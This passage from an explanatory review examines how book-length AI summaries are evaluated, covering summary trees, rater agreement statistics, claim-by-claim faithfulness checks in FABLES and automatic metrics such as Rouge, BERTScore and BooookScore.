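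Ranking models by local ratings is easier than guaranteeing that a summary is good. All the models split books by the same rule, so they probably all lost many of the same clues. Local ratings could show which model worked best within that tree, but not how much the tree itself hurt the summaries or whether another way of dividing the book would be better.

### Judging each step against the book

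Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting labelers and the model consult the book, but did not try it. The task at each node would then be to summarize the entire stretch of the book below it, using the lower-level summaries only as aids. If B(v) is that stretch, the score becomes s(y(v), B(v)), which at the root is the whole-book score. The researchers thought this might reduce the accumulation of errors, especially if the model could also answer questions about the text.

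One obstacle was the extra reading for labelers. A height-1 node with ten leaves covers about 6,000 tokens of the book, which would take 25 minutes to read at the labelers' speed for leaves. The whole task normally took them 10 to 15 minutes. At the root, reading a 120,000-token book would take more than eight hours.

A labeler would therefore have to choose which passages to consult. The labeler can check a statement by tracing it down the tree to its source, but can't find an omission this way. In the Lane story, none of the summaries is confusing or contradictory, so a labeler who opened the book only when something seemed wrong would never open it. Letting labelers consult the book would probably improve faithfulness more than coverage, unless they read most of it.

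Ou and Lapata's method, which supplies source text during merging, resembles this on the model's side but is more restricted. At each level, the program chooses only from passages it kept at the level below, so a sentence it drops from the first chapter can't return later. One version uses the model's summary as a search query, which favors passages about things the summary already mentions. With the larger model, that version scored 44.3 for facts shared with professional summaries, compared with 42.2 for ordinary merging and 45.6 for the version that selects important sentences. The version that asks the model to cite its own supporting passages scored 40.8.

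In their check of one novel, the summary written with selected sentences from the source text had a similar structure to the ordinary one but covered noticeably different key events. Its higher share of correct claims may therefore come partly from describing different events, not only from correcting mistakes.

Christiano's idea of letting a later step question a model that had read an earlier part could improve coverage more. In the Lane story, a model reading the third chapter could ask whether anyone else had misspelled "receive". This avoids the problem of the two novels with identical openings, because later chapters now influence what the system takes from the first one. But the model still has to notice that an affectionate joke is worth asking about, and labelers would have to judge its choice of questions as well as the answers. Christiano acknowledged that many problems would not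 divide so cleanly, and thought the project should probably have started with more complicated divisions.

### Averaging the scores of chapters

A related experiment tested whether judgments of separate chapters can predict readers' opinions of a whole novel. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories*, collected the average Goodreads ratings of 600 novels published in 2024 or January 2025. The novels averaged 121,000 tokens. On a test set of 150, the researchers compared three ways for a language model to score a book:

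- **Averaging:** the model scores each chapter, with a summary of the earlier plot for context, and a program averages the scores.
- **Incremental updating:** the model revises its review and scores after each chapter.
- **Summary-based scoring:** the model scores the book from a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and some excerpts.

Two models also scored entire books in one pass, but only books that fit within 128,000 tokens. The table gives Kendall's τ between the models' overall scores and readers' average ratings.

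| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 | Llama 3.1-70B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging chapter scores | 0.152 | 0.151 | 0.138 | 0.116 |
| Incremental updating | 0.109 | 0.116 | 0.099 | 0.067 |
| Summary-based scoring | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 0.124 |
| One pass over the book | 0.055 | 0.048 | not tested | not tested |

All of these correlations are weak. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.152 means the model put about 58% of pairs of novels in the same order as readers did, compared with 50% for guessing. With 150 books, unrelated rankings could easily produce a τ as far from zero as 0.1, so the small differences between averaging and summary-based scoring mean little. Averaging beat incremental updating for all six models that Yang and Jin tested, though always on the same books. They thought updating required the model to do too much at once and that inconsistencies built up over repeated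 revisions.

The poor results for a single pass show that giving a judge the whole book doesn't guarantee a good whole-book judgment. However, the models in this comparison all date from 2024 or earlier, and Yang and Jin found that the models' critiques of entire books were often generic.

If a novel has 30 chapters and the model gives the ending 1 out of 5 instead of 5, the average falls by only 0.13, although a bad ending can spoil the book for a reader. For five of the six models, averaged plot scores still agreed better with readers' overall ratings than summary-based plot scores did, even though plot is where averaging might be expected to do worst. Because those ratings covered more than plot, the plot scores may have reflected qualities that run through every chapter, such as likable characters. A missing clue is different, because good summaries of the other chapters can't make up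 for it.

The choice of judge mattered more than how the book was divided. Yang and Jin trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 176,000 reader reviews of the other 450 novels. Using summary-based scoring, it reached a τ of 0.277, nearly twice the best result from the untrained judges. The reviews gave it feedback on whole books, which the labelers' ratings of single steps could not provide.

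## How readers score whole-book summaries and how far they agree

Wu and colleagues took the ground truth for their test from people who had read each book in full, so the test can be no more reliable than those readers' scores.

### The test on 40 books

Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-review site Goodreads. Two labelers read and summarized each book, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7, both overall and separately for accuracy, coverage, coherence and abstraction.

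The models had either 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. At each size, one model learned only by imitating human summaries, one also had reinforcement learning on the first subtree, and one had it on the full tree. Each model summarized every book three times, with the text split into passages at slightly different places each time, for a total of 120 summaries per model.

Readers had to allow for length. If one summary had 100 tokens and another had 200, they were to decide which made better use of its length. A short summary could therefore get the same score as a long one that contained more of the story.

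On average, human summaries scored well above every model's. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. But 5% of 120 is only six summaries, and when many scores are uncertain, the highest are likely to be somewhat too high. Reinforcement learning gave significantly better results than imitation alone for the larger models, but the improvement was smaller for the 6-billion-parameter models.

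The models' summaries of nonfiction scored higher than their summaries of fiction. When the books are ranked by the average score of these summaries, the six nonfiction books come 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th. Wu and colleagues did not consider this strong evidence, but if the type of book made no difference, ranks this high would occur less than once in 40,000 times. A more likely explanation is that the models already knew something about the subjects of these books, such as Barack Obama's presidency.

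### What agreement of "nearly 80%" means

Wu and colleagues report that when two labelers compared a pair of model-written summaries of the same book, they judged the same one better nearly 80% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.6.

The readers' accuracy in picking the better summary is harder to work out. If each reader independently picks it with probability p, two readers agree with probability p<sup>2</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>, which is 80% when p is about 0.89. But they would also agree 80% of the time if 60% of the pairs had an obvious winner and they guessed on the rest. Such readers could tell a good model from a bad one, but couldn't help choose between two nearly equal ways of building the tree. Some pairs were probably easy, since the models ranged from a small one trained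 by imitation to a much larger one trained with reinforcement learning.

Agreement about relative quality also doesn't depend on how strict the readers are. If one reader gives two summaries 6 and 4 and the other gives them 4 and 2, they agree about which is better, although their scores for each summary differ by two points.

### Agreement about single claims

Kim and colleagues had readers judge summaries claim by claim. For the two books that had a second reader, both readers labeled the same 115 claims and agreed on 91.3% of them.

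This looks much better than 80%, but most of the claims were true. Two readers who called nearly everything faithful would often agree even if they had paid no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

p<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement, and p<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected if both readers assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.621 with p<sub>o</sub> at 0.913, so p<sub>e</sub> must be (0.913 − 0.621)/(1 − 0.621), or about 77%. Two readers who each call 87% of claims faithful would agree that often by chance, since 0.87<sup>2</sup> + 0.13<sup>2</sup> is about 0.77.

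The following invented split of the 115 claims would produce the same two figures.

| | Second reader: faithful | Second reader: any other label |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader: faithful** | 95 | 5 |
| **First reader: any other label** | 5 | 10 |

The readers agree on 105 claims. But they agree on only 10 of the 20 claims that at least one of them objects to, and those 20 matter most to anyone looking for errors.

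With 115 claims, the 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.40 to 0.85. The real uncertainty is greater because all the claims come from two books and depend on a few readers.

Readers were more consistent with themselves than with each other, giving the same label both times to all 46 claims that recurred in a later summary. If they had contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted each other, the chance of all 46 labels matching would be under 2%. Their disagreements therefore probably came more from lasting differences in memory or interpretation than from carelessness. However, recurring claims are likely to concern major events, which are easier to judge.

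The kappa of 0.62 is not directly comparable to the 0.6 calculated for the book ratings, although the two figures are close. Wu and colleagues' readers compared entire summaries and could penalize omissions, whereas Kim and colleagues' readers labeled statements already in a summary, so an omission could not affect the labels. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Equally careful readers would usually get a lower kappa on summaries with very few errors, because chance agreement would be higher.

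Agreement can be much higher when the claims are designed to be clearly true or false. In *LongNovel*, two researchers labeled pairs of summaries in which one summary had an error and the other did not. Their kappa ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other types, including wrong numbers and invented events. In the NoCha test, 148 of 152 labels matched. Half of the claims are false by design, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.95. Summaries that models write freely contain more half-truths and matters of interpretation. For example, one of Kim and colleagues' readers rejected a claim that a character was torn about confronting his past because, in the reader's opinion, the character made no real effort to do so.

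### What goes into an overall score

Readers who agree on the facts can still give a summary different overall scores, because they may care about different qualities. Wu and colleagues let each labeler decide how much abstraction should count. The best human summary of *In an Instant* got 6.3 overall despite a 3.0 for abstraction, so its readers can't have given abstraction much weight. One model's summary of *Transcendent Kingdom*, which kept returning to the same quarrel between the narrator's parents, got 3.0 for accuracy but 1.0 for coherence and 1.5 overall.

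Chang and colleagues asked readers to compare summaries produced by hierarchical merging and incremental updating, and collected separate preferences for different qualities. The readers did not know which method had produced which summary. The table gives the full results for the 100 pairs of summaries.

| Question | Preferred merging | Preferred updating | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 54 | 44 | 2 |
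| More detailed | 11 | 83 | 6 |
| Better structure and pacing | 59 | 35 | 6 |
| More logical and easier to understand | 53 | 38 | 9 |

One method almost certainly gave more detail, but the 54 to 44 split in overall preference could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally popular, a gap at least that large would occur more than a third of the time. Some readers liked the extra detail enough to accept a less coherent summary, so overall preference partly depends on how much each reader values detail.

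These readers judged the summaries alone, so different memories of the books cannot explain the split. It may have come from differences in taste or between the pairs. Only one person judged each pair, so there is no way to calculate how far the readers agreed. If taste was the main cause, hiring more readers would give a better estimate of how many people prefer each method, but it would not make one method better for everyone.

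Readers disagreed even about what was confusing. Chang and colleagues showed readers passages that another reader had marked, along with that reader's question, and they accepted 79.7% of the marks as legitimate.

### Replacing one rating with many small ones

One way to reduce disagreement is to ask for many narrow judgments and calculate the score from them. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words. Only 44 of the papers had people evaluate summaries of that length, and 37 of those relied on judgments of the summary as a whole. Only 12 reported how far the raters agreed.

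Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of scoring faithfulness on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In the first, three people rated each summary as a whole. In the second, three people marked each short unit, often a clause, as supported by the source or not, and the score was the percentage supported. For the stories, the standard deviation between raters was 18.5 points out of 100 with the first method and 6.8 with the second. The average across the three sets of summaries fell from 14.0 to 7.8. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order.

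Some of this improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. When a summary is split into 20 units, a disagreement about one unit changes the score by five points, whereas two people who notice the same errors might rate the whole summary 60 and 90. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues also reused whole-summary ratings from an earlier study and hired new people to judge the individual units, so differences between the two groups may have contributed.

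Judging a random half of the units saved work and kept the ranking of summaries similar (Kendall's τ was 0.78 to 0.89), but it increased the standard deviation by 30% to 40%. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source did not help people find planted errors (accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them), and nearly all the raters who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the entire source. Raters would therefore still need to have read the novel, even if the questions were narrower.

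The experiment covered only faithfulness, and the stories were about 5,000 words long. Every unit had the same weight, so naming the wrong murderer would count no more than getting the color of a coat wrong. Readers could not mark a missing event, because it had no unit. An overall rating can include both errors and omissions, weighted by importance, but readers then have to decide how much each one matters, which gives them more room to disagree.

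### Strict and lenient readers

*Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) provides the most detailed recent agreement figures for full-length books. The study tested answers to questions about classic novels, such as which cough recurs in *Black Beauty* and what it comes to mean, each requiring evidence from distant parts of the book. Three people who knew the book scored each of 191 answers from 1 to 10, and a panel of four from a university English department agreed on a fourth score.

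The two most lenient readers gave an average of 7.7, while the panel gave 4.7. One question asked why the narrator of *Persuasion* dismisses Dick Musgrove so harshly, and the system explained a different dismissal. The lenient readers gave this answer 6.25 and 7.5, while the third reader and the panel both gave it 1.0.

Krippendorff's alpha, which is like kappa but treats close scores as smaller disagreements, was only 0.22 for the four scores. Sumit and colleagues concluded that the readers ranked the answers alike and differed mainly in how much they deducted for mistakes. Leniency clearly mattered, but alpha was only 0.28 between the two lenient readers, so they also disagreed about which answers were better.

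Researchers can correct for strictness if they have enough ratings from each person. Yang and Jin did this when they trained their model on Goodreads reviews, because some users rate much more harshly than others. They converted a rating S to

S′ = σ<sub>site</sub> × (S − μ<sub>user</sub>)/σ<sub>user</sub> + μ<sub>site</sub>,

where μ is an average rating and σ a standard deviation, for either the user or the whole site. Suppose a strict user's ratings average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the site's average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8. That user's 4 then becomes 4.8. The correction does nothing about taste, and Yang and Jin found that enjoyment and emotional impact strongly affected readers' ratings of novels.

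Memory and judgments of importance matter more when readers score summaries. A reader can look up a doubtful statement, but has to notice an omission from memory, then decide whether the missing material was important enough to include in a few hundred words. Wu and colleagues' readers had recently read the book, which should have reduced forgetting. But each had also just written a summary of it, and may have been harder on summaries that left out what their own included.

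### What two readers per book can establish

The average of several scores is more reliable than a single score. If r is the reliability of one score, meaning the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the answers, the average of k scores has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Sumit and colleagues found r = 0.29, or 0.46 after allowing for leniency. With four scores, the reliability rises to 0.62 or 0.77. By the formula, two scores would give only 0.45 or 0.63. These figures might not carry over to book summaries, but they show how uncertain the average of two readers' scores can be.

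Two readers are also too few to settle a disagreement. If one gives a summary a 6 and the other gives it a 3, the scores don't show which reader misremembered the book or whether they value different things. A score of 6 for one of the model's summaries is therefore weak evidence that other readers would find it as good as a person's.

Comparing models is easier, because each reader's strictness largely cancels out. Suppose each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The average of two ratings of one summary has an error of about 0.7 points. If two models each write three summaries of each of 40 books, and each summary gets two ratings, the difference between the models' average scores has an error of about 0.09 points. Errors that readers share, such as a common liking for one model's style, would not average out.

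Two readers per book were therefore enough to show that people wrote much better summaries than the models, but were less suited to detecting small differences, such as whether training on the full tree was slightly better than training on the first subtree.

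## Checking a summary claim by claim

Judging each statement in a summary separately shows which ones are wrong, which an overall score doesn't, and makes errors harder to overlook. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of mostly short summaries that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful. A single unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but in two of the collections the labels clearly followed the average quality of the sentences more closely than this rule. The evidence from the other two was mixed. A reviewer also checked 78 sentences that five language models had all flagged in summaries labeled faithful, and found 61 of them wrong or unsupported.

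For FABLES, Kim and colleagues had people check summaries of whole books in this way.

### From a summary to a list of claims

The procedure had four steps:

1. Five models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus) each summarized 26 recent books by hierarchical merging. This produced 130 summaries, averaging about 600 tokens.
2. GPT-4 split each summary into claims that a person could understand without seeing the rest. Its instructions were to use names instead of pronouns, to include the time, place and cause where possible, and to write at most two sentences per claim.
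3. Someone who had read the book labeled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. Readers gave reasons for about half of their labels and quotations for nearly all of them.
4. The reader then commented on the claims as a whole, including what they left out, whether events were in the right order and whether minor matters got too much attention.

One of the books was *Divine Rivals*, Rebecca Ross's fantasy about two competing journalists, Iris Winnow and Roman Kitt. One sentence of Mixtral's summary contains several claims: Iris longs to write about significant issues, she and Roman share a complicated background, he is a talented storyteller, and he "is being pressured by his father to join the family business".

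GPT-4 turned the last part into the claim "Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father to join the family business." The reader labeled it unfaithful, because Roman's father bribes people to get Roman his dream job. Another claim covered Roman's storytelling, but none of the 23 claims covered the complicated background or Iris's longing to write about significant issues, so the reader never judged those details.

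### Results for the five models

The readers labeled 3,158 claims, and 77% were faithful. Kim and colleagues generated the summaries in February 2024, so the results are for models that are now old.

| Model | Tokens per chunk | Claims per summary | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 23 | 91% | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 26 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
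| GPT-4-Turbo | 100,000 | 22 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 23 | 72% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 28 | 69% | 17% | 11% | 3% |

Claude's figures exclude two books for which it declined to merge the summaries. For one of them, *The Guest*, it received one summary of the story and another of what looked like a table of contents, and replied that they did not seem to belong together. GPT-4 split this reply into claims, and the reader found none of them completely correct. With both books included, 89% of Claude's claims were faithful.

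According to the paper's appendix, only four of the 130 summaries were wholly faithful, though a footnote elsewhere gives the number as five. In the worst summary, two thirds of the claims were wrong or only partly right.

A summary can easily contain an error even when each claim is likely to be true. If each of n claims is true with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole summary is true with probability p<sup>n</sup>. For Claude this is 0.91<sup>23</sup>, or about 11%, so we would expect two or three of its 24 summaries to be wholly faithful, but none was. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it is about 1 in 2,000, yet two of its 26 summaries were wholly faithful. GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors were therefore not spread evenly. Some books may have been much easier to summarize, or some readers more lenient.

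The ranking doesn't show whether dividing a book makes its summary less faithful, because chunk size varied along with the model. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude could often process a whole book at once, while GPT-4 received dozens of short passages. Claude's lead could come from the larger chunks, from being a better model, or from both. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are more closely related, and their shares of faithful claims were almost equal even though GPT-4-Turbo's chunks were nearly 50 times as large. This suggests that small chunks did not make the summaries much less faithful, but a proper test would use the same model with both sizes.

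### What the false claims got wrong

Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the 247 unfaithful claims and left out the rest because the readers' reasons were unclear. The largest group, 38.6%, misdescribed the state of a character, relationship or place. In one fantasy novel, fairies are born with magic that reaches full strength at 25, but in a summary the magic first appears at that age. Another 31.5% described events that did not happen as stated. Mistakes about causes or motives and mistakes about setting, themes or structure each made up 11.2%. The remaining 7.5% were about what characters thought or felt.

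Some false claims were easy to refute, such as one that placed a gathering at Victor's house when it was at Helen's. But half of the claims (50.2%) needed indirect reasoning, so the reader had to combine several pieces of evidence or argue that nothing in the book supported the claim. In one summary, for example, two characters, Alex and Jack, bond over their shared experiences. The reader objected that they had none, since Jack comes from a wealthy, privileged home and the little the book reveals about Alex suggests a very different life.

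A labeler supervising one step of a summary tree could use the right passage to correct the address, but probably could not tell from a single passage that Alex and Jack have nothing in common.

Another 5.7% of the false claims needed information from outside the book. One summary called *Wildfire* the first novel in its series. The reader couldn't check this from the text but knew that it was the second. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses a separate label for sentences that people can verify only with outside knowledge, and requires a link to a reliable source. In FABLES, a reader who didn't know the order of the series might have chosen "can't verify" for the claim about *Wildfire*.

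### Precision and coverage

The share of true claims measures precision. If S is the set of claims in a summary, T the set of statements that are true of the book, and K the set of facts a good summary should contain, then

precision = |S ∩ T| / |S|

coverage = |S ∩ K| / |K|

Precision is easier to measure than coverage because the summary supplies the list S, while someone must first decide what belongs in K. A summary containing only trivial truths would have 100% precision but could have almost no coverage.

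*Divine Rivals* is a less extreme example. Iris exchanges letters with a stranger called Carver, who turns out to be Roman. GPT-4-Turbo's summary describes Carver as a mysterious figure and never reveals who he is. The claim about their letters is true, so omitting the twist does not lower the summary's score. One reader complained in a general comment that a summary of the book missed the "huge plot point" that Carver and Roman are the same person, but the comment did not affect the score.

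Kim and colleagues coded the comments on all the summaries. The table gives the share of each model's summaries that drew a particular complaint.

| Complaint | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important material missing | 52% | 81% | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| Events out of order | 33% | 36% | 46% | 50% | 62% |
| Too much weight on minor matters | 21% | 35% | 19% | 31% | 46% |
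| Vague or generic statements | 0% | 23% | 4% | 38% | 38% |

Readers found something important missing from about half of Claude's summaries, even though 91% of the claims in them were true. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo had the same share of true claims, but readers complained of omissions in 17 of GPT-4's summaries and 21 of GPT-4-Turbo's, a difference that could be due to chance. For every model, the most common omission was a key event, which was missing from 33% to 65% of the summaries, depending on the model.

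These percentages are probably too low. Readers were asked to report major omissions, but they did not work through a list of what each summary should contain, and they may not have mentioned everything they noticed. The coding also treats a summary missing one event the same as one missing ten. The comments about order are harder to interpret because readers saw a list of claims instead of the original prose, and splitting the summary may have removed words that made the sequence clear.

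At least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book, compared with about 8% of GPT-4-Turbo's. In Claude's list for *Divine Rivals*, the last three of the 22 claims describe the plans of the god Dacre in the final chapter. Kim and colleagues suspected that models have trouble processing very long inputs evenly. If so, giving a model the whole book may avoid some of the losses of a summary tree but introduce a different imbalance.

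The models also included material from outside the story, such as acknowledgments and author biographies. For each model except Claude, this affected 19% to 35% of summaries. Some of the material was accurate. For example, Mixtral's last claim about *Divine Rivals* lists the people the author thanks. In its summary of another fantasy novel, GPT-4-Turbo invented an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator, apparently because the book's last pages mention the author's social media accounts. The invented characters lower a summary's precision, but accurate acknowledgments do not.

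### Claims that no quotation can settle

Readers could not find a quotation for or against 107 of the claims. Many broad claims were hard to document because a theme is a pattern across many scenes. One reader thought 20 or 30 quotations could support some of the claims.

Even good quotations could be hard to use. Claims name the characters, but a quoted passage often refers to them only as "he" or "she", so someone who hasn't read the book can't tell whether the passage is relevant. Kim and colleagues examined the evidence for rejecting false claims and found that only a little over half of the quotations covered every part of the reader's reasoning.

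Vague claims can also inflate precision, because they are hard to get wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo's list for *Divine Rivals* includes the claims that Iris struggles with loneliness and worry, which would fit many novels, and that characters such as Dacre and Enva have sinister plans. Vagueness may be one reason GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote two of the four wholly faithful summaries despite having the second-lowest precision.

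### How much the splitting matters

Kim and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's claims and could trace every one to its summary, with nothing added or changed. Even so, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. They also compared 20 full summaries with the claims extracted from them. Of 371 sentences, 14 had no corresponding claim. Twelve of these were generic, such as a remark about intrigue and danger, and two contained minor details. The researchers judged that smaller omissions within sentences, like those in the example about Roman, did not affect the story.

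At least one published list contains a worse mistake. Mixtral wrote that a town was preparing to fight an unknown enemy and then, after a hyphen, named the enemy as Dacre, god of the Underlings. The list splits this into a claim that the enemy was unknown and the fragment "Dacre, the god of the Underlings." GPT-4 was instructed to separate claims with hyphens, so a program probably treated the hyphen in the sentence as the start of a new claim. A reader could then wrongly mark the summary down for not identifying the enemy.

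Newer models also split text accurately. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), a reviewer checked 206 sentences that GPT-5.5 had extracted from news summaries and judged 204 of them accurate. This result doesn't establish how finely a model should divide a text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models extracted claims from news articles, and the average ranged from 14 claims per article with Gemma-27b to 22 with GPT-4o.

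The score depends on how sentences are split into claims. Suppose a sentence has four parts and one is false. It is 75% faithful if each part is a separate claim, but 0% if the whole sentence is one claim, because a partly supported claim doesn't count as faithful. In the sample from FABLES, GPT-4 produced only about 1.2 claims per sentence, so many claims had several parts. This probably explains much of the "partly supported" group, which included 13% of all claims. If each of these counted as half a true claim, GPT-4's score would rise from 78% to 86%, and Claude's from 91% to 94%.

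Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, used 22 of the same books, kept the original chunk summaries, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 merge them again. A different program then extracted 734 claims, about 33 per summary. The researchers counted a claim as supported only if every part of it was, which should make the test stricter. Yet 88% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's claims and 86% of GPT-4's passed, compared with 72% and 78% in FABLES.

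The finer division probably accounts for some of the increase, but Metropolitansky and Larson also removed redundant claims and labeled about half of the claims themselves. They accepted the other half because those claims repeated information that the original readers had already confirmed. A percentage of true claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the claims were split and labeled. Each model also summarized only half of the books, so the two-point difference between them doesn't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo had become the more faithful model.

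Equal weights are a separate problem. The summary of the invented story about Mrs. Lane contains roughly five claims: Peter is a soldier, his letters comfort his sick mother, Daniel sells the horse to pay the doctor, she recovers, and she and Daniel buy a foal. Only the claim about the letters is false, so the precision is 80%, although that claim conceals the point of the story. Weights would help. If w<sub>i</sub> is the importance of claim i, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the weighted score is

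Σ w<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>

If the letters had a weight of 6 and the other claims a weight of 1, the score would be 4/10, or 40%. Readers would still have to agree on the weights.

Deng and colleagues partly measured coverage at different levels of importance by dividing their list of facts for each passage into themes, supporting ideas and details. The models' answers included 76% to 95% of the themes, 43% to 64% of the supporting ideas and 11% to 38% of the details. A summary of a whole book should omit most details, so low coverage of them isn't necessarily a fault. Deng and colleagues gave every fact at a given level the same weight and left weighting by importance to future work.

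### Newer models

Both sets of claim labels cover only models from early 2024 or before. Several 2026 studies included newer models but measured other things. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) used model judges to score whole summaries by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and human evaluation generally agreed with the judges. These scores can show which summaries are better, but not how many of their claims are false. *LongNovel* labels summaries for errors, but half the summaries in its test set contain errors by design, so it can't show how often models normally make them.

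In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate human-written summaries alongside those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. The five datasets included very long documents, not all of them books. The human summaries scored higher than every model's on faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. GPT and Claude scored higher than the human summaries on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points.

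Liu and colleagues also used four automatic methods to split the summaries into claims and check them against outside sources. The human summaries again did better, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. On one dataset, however, they scored below the models' average when only the original document counted as evidence. The researchers attributed this to people more often adding correct background information, which counts as an error in such a check.

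All five developers have since released newer models. The share of true claims in book summaries has probably risen since Claude 3 Opus reached 91%, but none of these 2026 studies asked people who knew a book to label the claims in its summary. Even a large improvement might leave most summaries with at least one error. If errors are independent and a summary has 23 claims, only 31% of summaries would be free of errors when 95% of claims are true. For nine out of ten summaries to be free of errors, 99.5% of claims would have to be true.

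## Can a program or a model score the summary?

Hiring readers costs $40 per summary, so researchers can't do it every time they change a model. Automatic scoring is much cheaper, and its methods differ mainly in whether they compare the summary with a reference summary, compare it with the book, or use the summary alone.

### Comparing it with a reference summary

*BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) pairs out-of-copyright books with summaries from online study guides. It includes 405 whole-book pairs, whose reference summaries average about 1,170 words.

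Besides Rouge-L, the measure used for NarrativeQA answers, researchers usually report Rouge-1 and Rouge-2. Rouge-1 counts the single words that two summaries share, in any order. If summaries of m and n words share k words, the score is 100 × 2k/(m + n). Rouge-2 does the same with pairs of neighboring words. BERTScore is designed to credit paraphrases too. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. A program then matches each word with the most similar word in the other summary and averages these similarities in both directions. The result lies between −1 and 1.

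The table gives the scores Wu and colleagues reported on BookSum. The oracle is a program that uses the reference summary to pick sentences from the book.

| Method | Rouge-1 | Rouge-2 | Rouge-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 46.6 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 0.082 |
| BertExt, a model that selects sentences | 36.7 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 0.028 |
| T5, a model trained on BookSum | 39.5 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 0.060 |
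| Summary tree, 6 billion parameters | 36.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 0.125 |
| Summary tree, 175 billion, full tree | 41.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 0.182 |
| Summary tree, 175 billion, first subtree | 43.2 | 10.6 | 17.1 | 0.178 |

The largest models beat every earlier system and came close to the oracle on Rouge-1. The smaller model scored lower than T5 on Rouge-1 but twice as high on BERTScore, so the two measures rank these models differently.

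Rouge depends heavily on length. Against an average reference of 1,170 words, a 300-word summary can score at most 2 × 300/(300 + 1,170), or about 41 out of 100, even if every word matches. This is why Wu and colleagues submitted the longer summaries from one level below the root. Wording also affects the score. Kryściński and colleagues noticed that study guides from different publishers covered the same content of a book in very different words, so even a good human summary could score low. They also doubted that BERTScore suits long, abstractive summaries, because scores fell steadily from paragraphs to chapters to whole books.

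Neither Rouge-1 nor BERTScore can establish that a summary is true. For example, OpenAI's summary of *Romeo and Juliet* makes a mistake about the poison. If the reference is "Romeo buys poison to kill himself at her grave" and a summary has "Juliet" in place of "himself", eight of the nine words match, so Rouge-1 is 89. BERTScore would also rate the false sentence highly, because nearly every word has an exact counterpart.

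The oracle's output is made up only of sentences from the book, so it contains no invented events. Yet its BERTScore is less than half that of the large summary-tree models, which often confused characters. Kryściński and colleagues had people rate factual accuracy only for summaries of single paragraphs, because the chapters and books were too long. Their study therefore provides no evidence that either measure tracks accuracy at book length.

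### Scoring the summary alone

Chang and colleagues developed BooookScore, a metric that needs neither a reference summary nor the book. They based it on the 1,193 confusing passages that their four readers marked in GPT-4's summaries of 100 new books. Of these, 353 were in summaries made by hierarchical merging and 840 in summaries made by incremental updating. The researchers sorted the passages into eight types.

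| Type of error | What is confusing | Per 100 sentences, merging | Per 100 sentences, updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or object lacks explanation | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Discontinuity | The time or viewpoint changes suddenly | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
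| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Inconsistency | Parts of the summary contradict each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is unclear | 0.7 | 0.8 |

GPT-4 then took over the marking. It received definitions of the errors, two summaries with marked examples, the summary under test and one sentence from it. For each sentence, it either reported no confusion or wrote a question and named the type of error. The score is the share of sentences without a reported error:

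BooookScore = (sentences with no reported error) / (all sentences)

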